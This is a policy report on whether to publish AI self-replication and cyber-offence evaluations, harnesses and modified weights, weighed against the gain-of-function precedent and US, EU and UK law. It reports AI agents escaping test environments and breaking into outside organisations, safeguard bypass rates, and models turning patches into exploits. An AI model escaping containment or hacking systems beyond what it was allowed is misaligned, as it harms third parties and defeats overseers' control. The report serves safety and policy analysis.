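Few people can repeat a ferret experiment. Kawaoka's team worked in respirators and two pairs of gloves, at the second-highest of four containment levels. AI tests are far cheaper. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates that one long simulated attack costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. With open-weight models, the estimate is $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

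Developing a method costs more than repeating it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how a team at the research group Epoch AI used the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to attack the Firefox browser. The team spent more than $100,000, partly on an offline test environment. Once the set-up worked, a successful attack on each version cost about $1,000. Anyone who publishes such a set-up saves readers much of the difference. A rich attacker could pay the full price, so publication helps poorer and less skilled attackers most.

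Accidents have become as important as misuse in the debate about viruses. Undark cites a count of more than 2,300 laboratory-acquired infections between 1979 and 2015, and one infected worker could start an outbreak. Reuters reported in December 2026 that AI agents had also escaped from test environments and hacked other systems, in cases that OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed.

An escaped copy of an unmodified public model adds little danger by itself, because anyone can download the same file. The danger comes from the copy's instructions and harness. To spread, the copy also needs a vulnerable machine with enough computing power, whereas a flu virus can find a host in almost any crowded room. AI researchers can also run an outbreak on simulated machines with no internet connection, as the Toronto-led team did with its worm. Virologists have no equally good substitute for a live virus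 and an animal. The comparison is closer for a strengthened model, because one leaked file would give everyone permanent access to it.

### What defenders can do with a result

Virologists still disagree about whether the H5N1 papers helped anyone. Lipsitch, who has long doubted that laboratory mutations predict natural ones, told Undark that the papers provided no new information useful for developing countermeasures. Sutton replies that the two teams found different mutations with similar effects, all in the same surface protein. Researchers now check that protein in new strains and prioritize those with worrying changes for vaccine development.

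AI tests are more clearly useful when they expose a flaw in a particular program. Ament's team told Mozilla, which makes Firefox, about an unpublished flaw that the model had used, and Mozilla fixed it three days before the team published. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report a larger benefit from early access. Anthropic, where they work, restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

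A finding that models can copy themselves does not come with a comparable list of repairs. Administrators can watch for large file transfers and unexplained use of GPUs, but most of the other advice is ordinary security practice that many organisations already neglect. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), most attacks use known flaws that companies haven't patched, often because patches need testing and downtime. Knowing more helps such companies only if it leads them to act.

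### Defining the danger in advance

Rules for biology have repeatedly missed dangerous work. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* describes two Australian researchers who altered mousepox to make a contraceptive for mice and accidentally produced a deadlier virus. A rule based on researchers' intentions would not have covered their work. The American funding pause of 2014 also left out coronavirus studies involving the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Ralph Baric, a leading coronavirus researcher, suggested the reason was that the virus had already adapted to human receptors, so experiments on its transmissibility did not count as a gain of function.

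AI has a similar problem. *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?*, a forum post, defines the AI version as work that gives systems abilities "no sane person wants them" to have. That definition fails for computer security, where defenders want models that can find unknown flaws. The post's other question, how anyone could test a detector for dangerous abilities without building some of them, is harder to dismiss.

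Self-replication is easier to define than most dangers, because it can be tested by checking for a working copy on another machine. But the ability seems to come with ordinary command-line skill, so a rule against any training that improves it would cover much ordinary AI development. A narrower rule could cover only training intended to improve replication, but it would miss training that does so by accident, much as the mousepox experiment unintentionally produced a deadlier virus.

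### What governments can control

The United States controls virology research mostly through grants, which give officials little control over AI tests that cost a few dollars to a few thousand. AI researchers also don't need to order DNA or book a high-containment laboratory. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models reportedly doesn't cover open-weight ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

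Governments could also use money to change which models people choose. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) opposes a ban on open-weight models and proposes that the federal government commit tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose models meet safety and performance standards. Good, cheap models of this kind might attract honest users, but attackers would have no reason to give up the less safe models they had already downloaded.

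### The case for withholding

Even Baric, who defends much gain-of-function research, told Undark that the H5N1 work had produced a published template for making flu spread between ferrets. A working harness for an AI model is a better template than any virology paper, because the user doesn't have to master a laboratory technique.

In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues reviewed how biology, computer security and nuclear research handle dangerous information. They point out that a team can publish a withheld result later but can't take back a published one. They also discuss the "unilateralist's curse", which means that if several groups can each release something, the least cautious group effectively decides for all of them. Suppose ten teams have built the same dangerous harness, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to release.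 If they decide independently, the chance that at least one releases it is about 65%.

The New Atlantis also argues on political grounds that scientists can inform the public about a risk but have no special authority to decide how much of it other people should bear. People who might catch an escaped virus never agreed to take part in the experiment. Some virologists told the magazine privately that journals may reward riskier experiments even when safer ones would be as informative. AI evaluators have similar incentives, since an alarming demonstration attracts attention and perhaps funding.

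Companies may also gain from what they publish about competitors. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic sells Claude, so outside confirmation is valuable. CAISI had published its own assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber abilities twelve days earlier.

These are good reasons to let someone outside the team review a paper, but they don't show that the reviewer should usually refuse publication, or that officials would judge the danger better than specialists.

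### The case for publishing

Opponents of secrecy argue that the weights are already public, so attackers can run the model themselves and don't have to share what they learn. If researchers keep quiet, hospitals and software companies may be the last to find out what the model can do. Secrecy also protects bad research from scrutiny. Readers could see that Zhang and colleagues had overstated their findings on replication only because the paper included detailed tables.

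Open-weight models can also help defenders. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

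Lambert (2026) wrote *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October. Lambert considers the strain on security teams a sign that the system is working, since more people are helping to repair the internet. That is a rather hopeful reading of one bad month, although many of the flaws would have existed even if nobody had disclosed them.

The argument that everything is already public is convincing for findings and scores, but much weaker for harnesses and modified weights, which nobody has until a team builds and releases them.

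### The rival comparison with software flaws

Computer security offers another precedent, one that many AI evaluators know better than virology. A researcher who finds a serious flaw normally tells the vendor privately and allows up to 90 days for a fix before publishing. Without a deadline, the vendor could keep the flaw secret indefinitely and might never repair it.

AI has strained this practice. The security expert Himanshu Anand argues that the assumptions behind it no longer hold, including that whoever finds a flaw is probably the only person who has, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Fixes can also reveal the flaws they correct. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. In Ament and colleagues' experiments, GLM-5.3 used fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to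 users to compromise all six Firefox versions tested. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours. A similar effort against Google Chrome failed.

Private notice still works for flaws that a model finds in other people's software. It works badly for the model itself, because the developer can't patch downloaded copies and the ability to break into servers isn't a bug with a neat fix. It's the owners of all the machines the model might attack who could reduce the danger, so there is no single vendor to notify and no obvious date to end the waiting period.

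Privately notifying a developer is most useful before the weights are public. Moonshot made Kimi K3 available on July 16 and planned to release the weights by July 27. During those eleven days, a tester who found something alarming could have asked the company to postpone the release or retrain the model. After the release, delaying publication of the finding could only give others time to strengthen their defences.

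### How far do open-weight models trail closed ones?

That time depends partly on how soon open-weight models reach the abilities of the best closed ones. In July, AISI estimated that they trail by four to seven months in cyber ability. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, on 70 short tasks. In longer simulated attacks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

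AISI did not tune its set-up for the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It also warned that its estimate does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the large advance that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself when it was released in August, but that doesn't make it as good as Mythos. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's later estimate for Epoch AI, ranks GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model.

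Epoch AI found that open-weight models were an average of four months behind the leading models in general ability in early 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November and 93 days behind on December 3. The gap grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers prepare their models for the tests they can see.

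A lag measured in months can also obscure a qualitative difference in ability. In the joint British and American assessment, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target in 41 exploit-building tasks, while the most capable closed models did so in 20 on average. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the remaining gap more to unreliability over long operations than to a lack of basic security knowledge. Self-replication is a long operation, so open-weight models might be further behind on it. AISI tested only cyber ability and says its results can't be extended to other abilities.

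### A calculation with invented numbers

The marginal risk of a publication depends on how much sooner attackers gain an ability because of it. A simple formula is:

net benefit = value of earlier defence − (expected harm per month of attacker access × months brought forward)

If someone published a harness that let an open-weight model do what only the best closed models can do today, attackers would not have to wait for a better open-weight model. AISI's estimate suggests that wait would be four to seven months, so publishing the harness could give attackers these capabilities at most that much sooner. It would save them less time if they would otherwise have built a similar harness themselves.

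Every other number here is invented. Suppose attackers with this ability have a 5% chance each month of causing $200 million in damage, so the expected harm is $10 million a month. Publishing the harness gives defenders a benefit worth $50 million. Publishing only the scores gives defenders a benefit worth $30 million and saves attackers half a month, because they learn which model to choose. The table shows the results under these assumptions, then with one assumption changed at a time, in millions of dollars.

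| Assumption | Harm per month | Months brought forward by the harness | Value of the harness to defenders | Net benefit of publishing the harness | Net benefit of publishing scores only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-month gap | 10 | 4 | 50 | +10 | +25 |
| Seven-month gap | 10 | 7 | 50 | −20 | +25 |
| Attackers would build the harness within a month | 10 | 1 | 50 | +40 | +25 |
| Attacks do three times the damage | 30 | 4 | 50 | −70 | +15 |
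| Defenders can use only a fifth of what they learn | 10 | 4 | 10 | −30 | +1 |

Publishing the harness changes from beneficial to harmful when it brings attackers' access forward by five months, which is within AISI's range. Publishing only the scores is better at both ends of that range, and publishing the harness becomes the better choice only if it brings access forward by less than two and a half months. The choice therefore depends most on how soon attackers would have gained access without the paper. The gap between open and closed models sets only an upper limit on that time.

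Nobody has measured well how quickly attackers could gain the same capability on their own. A state agency might need a few weeks, while a small criminal group might have to wait for the next model. If other honest researchers were about to publish the same harness, the value of earlier defence would shrink too. Giving the harness only to vetted defenders might be better than either publishing or withholding it. If they gained $45 million of the value, and the risk of a leak was equivalent to half a month of attacker access, or $5 million, the net benefit would be $40 million.

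The expected harm is even harder to estimate. At a workshop in 2015, Fouchier dismissed Lipsitch's risk calculations, saying "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense." Invented numbers can't settle whether to publish, but the two sides can use them to identify which facts they need to argue about.

The formula also shows why biologists may need to be more cautious. The virus in a gain-of-function paper might take decades to arise naturally, or might never arise. If the paper brought the danger forward by 30 years, $10 million a month would add up to $3.6 billion. Most AI harnesses bring an ability forward by months, because ordinary models keep improving. A model trained specifically to spread could be closer to the virus case if ordinary development would never have produced anything like it.

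## What may a researcher publish under American and European law?

Governments can rarely stop a cheap AI evaluation, but they may have some power to restrict publication, depending on what is being published. Suppose a university team downloads an open-weight model, tests how often it copies itself in an isolated network, and publishes the scores. The team later publishes its test harness, and finally the weights of a version it has trained to replicate better. The team has no secret information and has signed nothing that limits what it may publish.

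| What the team publishes | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| Harness | Probably lawful; how far a new law could restrict working code is unsettled | Probably outside the AI Act; a harness that breaks into computers may need an export licence | Unsettled: a crime if the team believes criminals are likely to use it |
| Modified weights | Probably lawful today; whether weights count as speech is unsettled | Probably lawful; unsettled if a little training greatly increases the risk | Unsettled, for the same reason as the harness |

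### When can an American court stop a publication?

The First Amendment makes it very hard for the American government to forbid a publication in advance (a "prior restraint"). In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that let judges close "malicious" newspapers, but it accepted that a government at war could block publication of troopships' sailing dates. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), it refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart, who voted with the majority, would have allowed a ban only if disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

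Replication scores fall far short of that standard. Someone who reads that a model succeeded in 27% of runs still has to build a harness, find a target and decide to commit a crime.

Detailed methods are a harder case. In 1979 the journalist Howard Morland worked out the principle of the hydrogen bomb from public sources and interviews, and a federal judge in Wisconsin barred *The Progressive* magazine from printing his article. The ban lasted about six months, until other publications printed similar information and the government dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on it. The government had relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapons even when a private person works it out. No comparable statute covers AI evaluations. To stop a researcher from putting a harness online, officials would have to meet something like Stewart's standard or find another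 law.

#### Is code speech?

American courts mostly treat source code as speech, but they allow more regulation of what code does than of what it expresses. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wanted to publish an encryption program when export rules required a licence to do so. A federal appeals panel held in 1999 that the code was speech and the licensing scheme an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

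*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is less favorable to the team. The court accepted that a DVD-unlocking program was speech but upheld an order against posting it online, because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. Congress could try to justify a law against powerful attack harnesses in the same way, but the government would have to show that the law served an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary.

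Courts have not settled whether model weights are speech. People don't write weights line by line and can't read them as they read source code, so the reasoning in *Junger* applies poorly to them. Researchers do study weights and learn from them, which supports the argument for protecting them as speech. But a court that accepted that argument could still follow *Corley* and uphold a rule directed at what the weights enable people to do.

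After publication, liability depends mainly on intent. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), an appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher, however, had conceded for the purposes of the case that it intended criminals to use the book. A university team that publishes a harness to warn defenders would have a much stronger defense.

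The team would have less freedom to publish if it signed a contract requiring prepublication review. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writings for review, although his book contained no secrets. A researcher who agrees to such review in return for early access to a model may also have to keep that promise.

### Export rules favour full publication

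The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations control software and technical information as well as goods. Someone who gives controlled technology to a foreign colleague inside an American laboratory may also need a licence, because the regulations treat this as a "deemed export". But two exclusions cover most academic work.

The first, in section 734.7, covers published material, meaning anything the public can obtain without restrictions on passing it on. This includes free downloads, as well as manuscripts that the team intends to publish and sends to foreign co-authors or reviewers. The second, in section 734.8, covers fundamental research, whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. It also protects unpublished results and code if the team intends to publish them. The team loses this protection if it accepts limits on publication for commercial or national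 security reasons, although a sponsor may check a draft for patentable ideas or its own confidential information.

The scores, the harness and the modified weights would all fall outside the regulations once the team had put them online for everyone. But the Commerce Department can change its exclusion for published material, and it has already removed some encryption software and some files for making guns from that exclusion.

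Because of these exclusions, tiered disclosure carries a greater legal burden than full publication, even though it is more cautious. If the team sends its harness only to twenty vetted researchers abroad, the harness is neither published nor awaiting publication, so the export rules apply. Most software can still go to most countries without a licence. But the control list includes software specially designed to create or deliver "intrusion software", which gets around a computer's protections, and a harness for breaking into servers might fit that description. A separate exception allows many exchanges between security researchers, though the team would have to check that each recipient qualified. It would have nothing to check if it put the same harness on a public website. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) make a related argument about biology in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining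 Biosecurity*, which says that rules meant to prevent the spread of bioweapons may be increasing the danger.

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule to control model weights directly. It added an entry, 4E091, to the control list for the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The rule left out models whose weights were already public, as noted in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a forum essay. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have stifled innovation, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Even if the rule had survived, it would not have stopped the university team from publishing a modified version of an open-weight model.

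### The directive that withdrew two models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department showed that it could restrict a model without an entry on the list. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person anywhere could receive Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The department ended the restrictions on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

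Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic said instead that officials were worried about ways around the models' safeguards, which it considered minor weaknesses common to other models.

The letter was an "is informed" letter, which imposes a new licence requirement on the company that receives it. The department regularly sends such letters to chip exporters, naming particular customers, and does not publish them, but it had never used one so broadly. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). A single department can therefore impose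 such a requirement in secret and without warning.

#### Is using a model the same as exporting it?

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the department probably stretched its authority. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. The department said in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release unless it reveals the technology itself, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Someone who sends Fable a question gets an answer but never sees the weights, the design or the source code.

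The government's best reply is distillation, but it is hard to see why that should turn ordinary use of a model into a release of its weights. In distillation, someone trains a new model on a very large number of another model's answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories do this. People can also work backwards, with difficulty, from a finished program to its source code, yet the regulations still exclude finished programs from deemed exports.

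Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested another theory, that a particular answer from a model could be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item. This is more plausible, since a model might well give instructions for producing a listed pathogen. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any such answers.

The essay also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the exclusion for published software. This argument seems weaker, because Anthropic had offered the public a service without releasing the software itself. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on June 23. The department withdrew the controls a week later, so the court may never decide the main question.

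#### What follows for the university team

The dispute about hosted access matters little for open weights, because anyone who downloads a weight file has the whole model. According to the *Harvard Law Review* essay, access to weights is probably a release of technology. The important question for the team is whether it has published the file. A public model is outside the export regulations, so a letter based on them should not be able to restrict it.

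The law is less certain before publication. If the team had trained a model to replicate and announced that it would post the weights in a month, the Commerce Department could send it a letter before then. The team would answer that the work was fundamental research, and that posting the weights would make them public and end the department's authority. The department might reply that posting was itself an export that needed a licence. No court has resolved this for model weights, and the court in the closest precedent, *Bernstein*, withdrew its ruling.

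The scores would be much harder to restrict. The June letter covered the two models but not research about them. Rozenshtein's question could arise for a transcript that contained technology on the control list, but the exclusion for published material would apply to the transcript too. Sanctions are not an easy alternative either, because Congress has barred the president from using the main sanctions law to block "informational materials".

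### Rules written for developers

On June 2, ten days before the directive, President Trump signed an executive order on AI that called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine top models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the framework and the Commerce Department's letter together amount to licensing in practice. That fairly describes a large developer's position, since a company that declines to cooperate knows what the department can do. But the university team has no unreleased frontier model to submit, and the order does not call for people who test a public model to submit their papers.

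Federal policy towards open-weight models could still affect the team's work. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reports that some officials had suggested restricting Chinese open models in response to claims that Chinese firms had distilled American ones. The article opposes a ban but says open-weight developers should reduce foreseeable risks as other developers do. A ban could keep American researchers from lawfully testing the Qwen models used in most of the replication experiments, unless it exempted research.

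State laws on frontier AI also do not regulate outside testers. California's Senate Bill 53 requires "large frontier developers" to assess and manage catastrophic risks, including risks from their internal use of models (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). These are organisations that themselves use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. A university that fine-tunes somebody else's model meets neither condition. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is likewise directed at large developers. Neither law requires a researcher to get permission before publishing an evaluation.

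### If the agent attacks a real computer

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. It poses little difficulty for a team that runs a downloaded model on its own hardware and attacks only its own servers, as Palisade did. Since *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), prosecutors have also had to show that a person entered a part of a computer that was off limits, not just that they misused access they already had. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy does not stop states from prosecuting or private parties from suing.

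The law is unsettled when an agent leaves its test network and breaks into someone else's machine, because researchers who did not choose that target may not have accessed it "intentionally". A court might find that they did if they had told the agent to attack whatever it could reach and had left the network connected to the internet. In one early case, a legal nonprofit sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime law after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

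The Act punishes people who knowingly send a program and thereby intentionally damage a computer. A team that posts the harness on its website as research code does not do this. If a criminal used the code, prosecutors would need evidence that the team meant to help. A paper that explains how to detect and stop the attack would make that intent difficult to prove.

### Does the EU AI Act apply to research?

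The EU's AI Act regulates AI products and the organisations that supply or use them. It neither requires anyone to submit a paper for review nor restricts publishing a score. The difficult cases arise when researchers release a working system or model with the paper.

Two exclusions in Article 2 of the EU AI Act protect research. Article 2(6) covers AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) covers research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes reading the two exclusions together to mean that the Act does not apply while a developer is still building and testing a model. Under this reading, the Act applies once the developer starts using the model internally,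 unless the model exists only for scientific research.

A public Qwen model was not developed solely for research, so Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act does not exempt it just because a university is testing it. Recital 25, an explanatory passage in the Act, confirms that other AI systems used in research remain subject to the rules (Future of Life Institute's online copy). But the main duties fall on the company that supplied the model, and the university team can test it without taking on those duties.

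Wernick and Meding (2025), in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, warn that researchers may lose the AI Act's research exclusions when they publish a model. Article 2(6) mentions putting a model into service but not placing it on the market, and the exclusion in Article 2(8) ends when the model reaches the market. A free download can count as placing a model on the market. Wernick and Meding think a court could separate the upload from the investigation, because the researchers could have investigated without uploading the model. They think this even though one could argue that uploading is part of research, since major conferences encourage it.

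One objection is that the EU's Charter protects freedom of science, but they reply that the Act's exclusions already reflect this protection. Another is that a model reaches the market only if someone supplies it "in the course of a commercial activity", which a university sharing a research model may not be doing. Under EU guidance on product rules, non-profit bodies can engage in commercial activity, depending on how regularly they supply a product and for what purpose, but occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists don't count.

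Wernick and Meding prefer a broad reading under which professional activity can be commercial. They rely partly on the Act's exception for personal, non-professional use, but that exception is in the definition of people who use AI systems, not those who supply them. A university that uploads one model free of charge with a paper seems closer to the occasional supplier than to a business. A company's research laboratory would have a weaker argument, because the same upload might also promote its products. The Court of Justice has not decided the point.

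#### The harness

The harness alone is ordinary software, but combined with a model it may become an "AI system", which the Act defines very broadly. The Act mostly exempts free and open-source systems, unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to special transparency duties. The high-risk category covers uses such as hiring, border control and medical devices. A research tool that makes a model copy itself between test servers does not obviously belong in that category, even if it could be dangerous if misused.

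Other European laws apply more directly to dangerous research. The Dual-Use Regulation, which the Dutch government applied to Fouchier's bird flu paper, also lists some tools for delivering intrusion software, and posting them publicly does not in itself exempt a researcher. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to punish people who distribute programs designed mainly for computer crime and intend them to be used for it. Germany's Constitutional Court also read the German offence narrowly in 2009, saying that it did not automatically cover tools with both lawful and criminal uses. A team that publishes for defenders is therefore fairly safe from prosecution, but it should check the export list before posting a harness that breaks into computers.

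### When modified weights become the team's responsibility

The Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models fall on the "provider", normally the organisation that develops a model and places it on the market. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), uploading a model to a public repository for the first time counts as placing it on the market. The rules apply wherever the provider is based, so an American or British team that posts a model for European users has to consider them.

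Someone who modifies a released model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning a risk that comes from the most capable models and could spread widely. The Commission's main indicator is computation, and a modifier probably becomes a provider if the extra training uses more than a third of the amount used to train the original model.

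The university team would be far below that level. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, and the threshold is a third of that, 9 × 10²³. If the team trained the model on another 100 million tokens, it would use about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, or one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. Training by trial and error would take more computation because the model has to generate its own attempts, but even a thousand times as much would be well under the threshold.

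If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much computation the original model used, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. The computation for the team's 100 million tokens would fall below both.

The one-third compute threshold is a poor test for dangerous capability research. Fine-tuning that takes little compute can undo a model's refusals, and a short course of training aimed at replication might also change the risk a great deal. A team doing this work could be a provider under the general test, but it almost certainly isn't one under the numerical test. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers specifically when they pass the one-third threshold, which gives the team a good argument that it is not a provider. But the same page says that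 the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines also say that the Commission's approach may change as the technology does.

If the team became the provider of a modified model with systemic risk, it would have to notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Its documentation would need to cover only the modification. These duties are demanding for a university department, and protecting the weights against theft makes little sense if the team intends to release them publicly.

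#### What the open-source exemption leaves in place

A provider that releases a model under an open-source licence would not have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities, write separate documentation for companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere. It would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. These exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk, which are the models most relevant to this report.

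To qualify for the open-source exemption, a model's licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it, and the provider may not charge for it. The Commission says that a research-only licence does not qualify. Wernick and Meding advise researchers to state that a model is only for scientific research and to require users to agree to that limit. They admit that this works less well for general-purpose models. A researcher who follows their advice may strengthen the claim to a research exclusion but lose the open-source exemption.

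The guidelines allow the provider of an open-source model to verify users' identities, if this does not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. They also allow proportionate safety terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to the public. The team could therefore ask people who download its model to identify themselves and forbid them to run it against other people's computers. But it could not restrict the model to a chosen group of laboratories and still call it open source.

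### Agents that left their test environments

The research exclusions became a practical problem in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed in July that unreleased models had left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations. The exclusion for testing before release was meant to let developers experiment freely, but these experiments harmed other people.

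The Commission has so far responded with information requests, which it had sent to more than 30 AI companies by early September, according to MLex (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents, but the Commission's AI Office found them insufficient and sent its own requests, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the first requests to providers of advanced models covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring, according to The Next Web's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). The security questions included whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

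The Commission had not opened formal investigations by December 6. Bloomberg reported that they could begin in December or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. A regulation setting out the procedure for such cases, including model evaluations and fines, took effect on August 10.

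#### Does an escape end the research exemption?

A Commission official told Euronews that the AI Office will not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. It also told MLex that internal use of a model might itself count as placing it on the market, and that it would examine each incident separately.

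Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, thinks the Act very clearly does not cover development and testing. He calls it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a developer has put an agent into service because the agent escaped. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute replies that nobody should read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" for an experimental agent that starts operating in the real world.

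Uuk is persuasive about what the law should do, but Scannell's reading of its wording is stronger. Placing a model on the market means supplying it, and a developer whose agent breaks out has not supplied it to anyone. The rule on real-world testing does not clearly help the Commission either, because the Act defines such testing as trying a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, which an accident does not do. The Commission has a stronger argument if the company was already using the model internally for other work, or if it should have assessed the risk as part of preparing the model for release.

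Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that case-by-case assessment does not give enough legal certainty. He said the EU would need to update the law if the exemption really covered escaped agents. In *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission had already promised to prioritize guidance on both research exclusions, but mainly in response to questions about medicines and medical devices.

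The Commission is questioning companies as providers of their own models, and a university team that only tests Qwen is not its provider. The team's immediate risk is that its agent escapes and damages someone's computer, in which case national police or the owner would probably act before the AI Office did. A team that had trained its own version of Qwen to spread would be closer to the dispute, especially if it had already published the weights. The exclusion for testing before release would then no longer cover that version, assuming the team counted as its provider.

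### The United Kingdom

Britain has no general AI law governing what researchers may publish. Its AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests models but does not regulate them. It gets access to unreleased models by agreement with developers and cannot order a university to withhold a paper. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found no British framework aimed at open-weight models. They expected the government to introduce an AI bill that year, but it did not.

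The team could ask the Institute for advice before publishing, which would be sensible for a powerful harness. The Institute's staff have run replication tests themselves and decided which details to leave out. But the team would not have to follow their advice, and following it would not give the team legal protection.

The greater legal risk comes from the Computer Misuse Act 1990. Section 1 makes it a crime to knowingly access a computer without authorisation, and more serious offences cover intentional or reckless damage to computers. A team that attacks only its own machines commits none of these. If its agent escaped, prosecutors could allege recklessness. They would have to prove that the team knew of the risk and unreasonably took it, but not that it wanted to cause damage. A team that had read about the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents would find it harder to claim that it had not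 foreseen an escape.

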